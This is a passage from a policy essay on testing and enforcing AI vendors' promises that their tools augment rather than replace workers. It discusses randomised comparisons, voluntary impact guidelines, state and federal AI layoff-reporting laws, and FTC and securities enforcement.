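Drawing lots matters because companies that buy the tool may already be planning to cut staff, or may be growing fast. Comparing them with companies that didn't want it would mix those differences with the tool's effect. One year is long enough to see a large effect, because support workers leave so often that a buyer can shrink its support staff quickly just by not refilling vacancies. But the comparison would miss job cuts that buyers make in the second or third year, after they have learned to rely on the tool.

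The table applies the jobs part of the promise to three invented results. The gap comes from dividing one group's staff at the end of the year by the other's, if both started at 100. In the top row, this gives 92 / 96 = 0.958, or 4.2% fewer workers.

| Change in support staff with the tool | Change without it | Gap | Promise on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| –8% | –4% | –4.2% | Broken |
| –8% | –6% | –2.1% | Kept |
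| +2% | +7% | –4.7% | Broken |

In the bottom row, the vendor could truthfully say that its customers employed more support workers than before. It would still have broken its promise, because those customers would have employed even more without the tool.

Chance can also decide the outcome, because companies' support teams grow and shrink for many reasons. Suppose the yearly change typically varies by about 20 percentage points from one company to another. With 200 companies in each group, a harmless tool would then fail the 3% test about one time in 15, and a tool that cut staff by 6% would pass about as often. With 50 companies in each group, the harmless tool would fail more than one time in five. A small vendor therefore can't make a meaningful promise of this kind alone, but several vendors could pool their customers.

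The buyers hold the payroll figures and may not want to share them. A vendor could offer a discount to those that do, and a lower price might also persuade companies to accept a late start. A vendor may reasonably decide that the promise isn't worth the expense, and it can then drop the claim about jobs and describe only what the software does.

### Voluntary assessment

The best-known tool for assessing these effects in advance is *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* (2023), from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups. Medicine tests new treatments before people rely on them, but the Partnership notes that AI developers have no established practice for assessing effects on inequality or job quality. The guidelines were its attempt to supply one, after two years of research that included economic modelling and work with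 frontline employees. Part of the modelling was Klinova and Korinek's framework for estimating how much demand for labour an AI system creates and how much it displaces.

A company using the guidelines goes through a list of "signals of opportunity" and "signals of risk", then turns to recommended practices, which differ for organisations that create AI and those that use it. Separate recommendations for vendors and buyers make it harder for either to treat jobs as the other's responsibility.

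But the assessment produces no number that anyone could check later. According to Partnership on AI's *Step 2*, the tool's instructions, one or more signals of opportunity indicate "a possibility of a positive impact". The organization's *Learn About the Guidelines* explains that the tool identifies areas that need deeper analysis, which would then estimate the size of the effects and who feels them.

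The organisation has invited companies to endorse the guidelines, test them and contribute examples. No vendor is known to have published an assessment and later compared it with what happened to jobs. An honest assessment might have led Google to reconsider describing a product that answered calls on its own as a way to empower support workers. The guidelines would not have exposed a vendor that ignored the risks, because nobody has to use them or publish the result.

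### Layoff notices and employer reports

American lawmakers have mostly tried to get information from employers, not vendors. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, describes rules in three states and a bill in Congress. Another New York bill would go further than any of the three states' rules. The table shows each measure's status and whether it would cover attrition, which is how Salesforce says it shed most of its 4,000 support jobs.

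| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Would it count jobs that employers stop refilling because of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's question on layoff notices | In use since 2025 | No |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | In force since October 2026 | No |
| California's SB 951 | Signed on 30 September 2026, not yet in force | No |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Passed by the legislature, unsigned in late August 2026 | Yes |
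| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Introduced in both chambers of Congress | Probably |

#### New York's empty box

Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) acts require companies planning large layoffs to warn workers and the government in advance. In 2025 the New York Department of Labor began requiring companies to disclose on these notices whether AI was a reason for the layoffs. Giella reports that no company cited AI in the following year.

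Over roughly the same time, the first eleven months of 2026, Challenger counted 142,393 planned job cuts across the country that employers attributed to AI, or 21% of all planned cuts. New York has about 6% of American jobs, so an even spread would have put some 8,500 of those cuts there. The two counts aren't fully comparable, because Challenger includes cuts too small to require a notice. But New York's count of zero is hard to explain unless employers give the state a different reason from the one they give the public.

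A survey of 1,000 American hiring managers suggests why. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, 59% admitted they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". They don't need to impress a state labour department. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

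New York's question would not have exposed a false promise of augmentation. Its empty record could even mislead people, because a vendor could cite it as official evidence that AI caused none of the job losses in large New York layoffs.

#### California's law and what lawmakers removed

California's law requires more detail when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating positions, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). The employer must state how many workers in each occupation are losing their jobs, which of their tasks it will automate, and what type of AI system it is using. It must also put the sentence "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the notice. The state's Employment Development Department will publish summaries every quarter.

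The bill that the Assembly committee examined in July 2026 would have required employers to identify the companies that developed, sold or leased the AI. Anyone could then have added up the layoffs linked to each vendor and compared the total with the vendor's promises. The enacted law requires employers to report only the type of system, so the summaries may show that chatbots replaced 600 support workers but not which companies supplied the chatbots.

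Lawmakers also dropped a requirement that employers notify the state when they permanently stop hiring for an occupation because of AI. Instead, the department must report to the legislature by January 2028 on how AI affects hiring, and it may recommend such a notice. The July version covered independent contractors, such as freelance translators, but the final law covers only employees. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

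The law would miss most of the job losses in transcription, translation and support. According to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), by the employment law firm Littler, it leaves the existing thresholds and penalties unchanged, so a mass layoff still means at least 50 people within 30 days at a site that employs 75 or more. Commonwealth Bank's 45 redundancies would have fallen just short of that threshold. A company that used an assistant tool to move its call centre to Manila would have to announce the move but probably not the tool, because the tool would not have automated anyone's job.

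California's law could still reveal a large, sudden replacement of workers by AI if the employer admits the cause. Giella says it takes effect in July 2027, but the enacted text sets no date, and most California laws start on 1 January. Either way, it has produced no notices yet. Connecticut's law, which also connects layoff notices to AI, has been in force only since October and has no known results.

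In May 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, separately ordered the department to build a dashboard of AI's effects on employment from unemployment insurance data. These records would not depend on employers' explanations for job cuts, but researchers would still need a comparison to identify AI's effect.

#### Annual reports

New York's AI Labor Information Act would come closest to providing the data needed to test the vendors' promise. According to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), it would apply to publicly traded companies and to businesses with more than 50 employees that operate in the state. Each year they would report how many workers AI had displaced, how many hours it had cut, and how many positions they had chosen not to refill because of it. They would also report the jobs and hours AI had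 added, so the figures could either support or contradict the promise.

A truthful report from a company like Salesforce would have shown a shrinking support team even if the company had dismissed nobody. But under the bill, the state would publish only totals by sector, region and business size. Those totals could discredit a claim that AI causes no job losses in customer service, but not a vendor's claim about its own tool. Employers would still decide which losses to attribute to AI, as they do on the layoff notices. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill by 27 August 2026.

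The federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the US Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in 2025, and House members followed in June 2026. Sara Jacobs, a House sponsor, says the data will also cover "hiring shifts". The bill would have the same weakness as the New York measures, since a company that prefers not to mention AI could give another reason for its layoffs.

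### Advertising and investor rules

Older laws against deception cover vendors' own statements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before they advertise them. In August 2026 it finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms (FTC, 2026). The firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000 to settle allegations that they had falsely claimed to offer customers an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". In 2025 the agency sued Air AI, which sold software for phone calls, over promises it made to small businesses about earnings and refunds.

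In both cases the alleged victims were buyers. A vendor that told call centres, without evidence, that its tool made workers 30% faster could face a similar complaint. The FTC would find it much harder to act against "augment, not replace", because the phrase is too vague to disprove and the workers it may mislead didn't buy anything. Since specific promises are easier to enforce, the law gives cautious vendors a reason to stay vague.

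Rules on statements to investors have a similar gap. American securities law punishes companies for misleading investors about facts that matter to an investment, but it protects many forecasts if the company adds suitable warnings. This protection does not cover initial public offerings, which may help explain why prospectuses contain so little about jobs.

Investors also rarely lose money because a company employs fewer people than it promised. They are at greater risk from the opposite false claim, that software does work that people are doing. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that AI completed purchases when workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand. It is therefore easier to use securities law against a false claim that AI has replaced workers than against a false claim that it augments them.

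### Could a law make vendors publish forecasts?

A state could require vendors to publish an impact statement, as mining companies must, but the requirement might conflict with constitutional protection for free speech. In November 2026, New York Governor Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made AI companies warn users about inaccurate answers (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). The legislature had passed it almost unanimously, but trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta, among others, had lobbied against it and warned that it might be unconstitutional.

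Hochul objected mainly that the bill covered every generative AI system, including those that produce art or fiction, where accuracy doesn't apply. A narrower rule might avoid that problem by applying only to vendors that make claims about jobs in their advertising and requiring them to publish the evidence.

A buyer can also ask for such evidence without a new law. A government agency buying call-centre software could require bidders to report how the number of support workers, including contractors, has changed at their existing customers. A union could ask for the same figures when an employer proposes a new tool. Vendors that charge per worker would have much of this data in their billing records.
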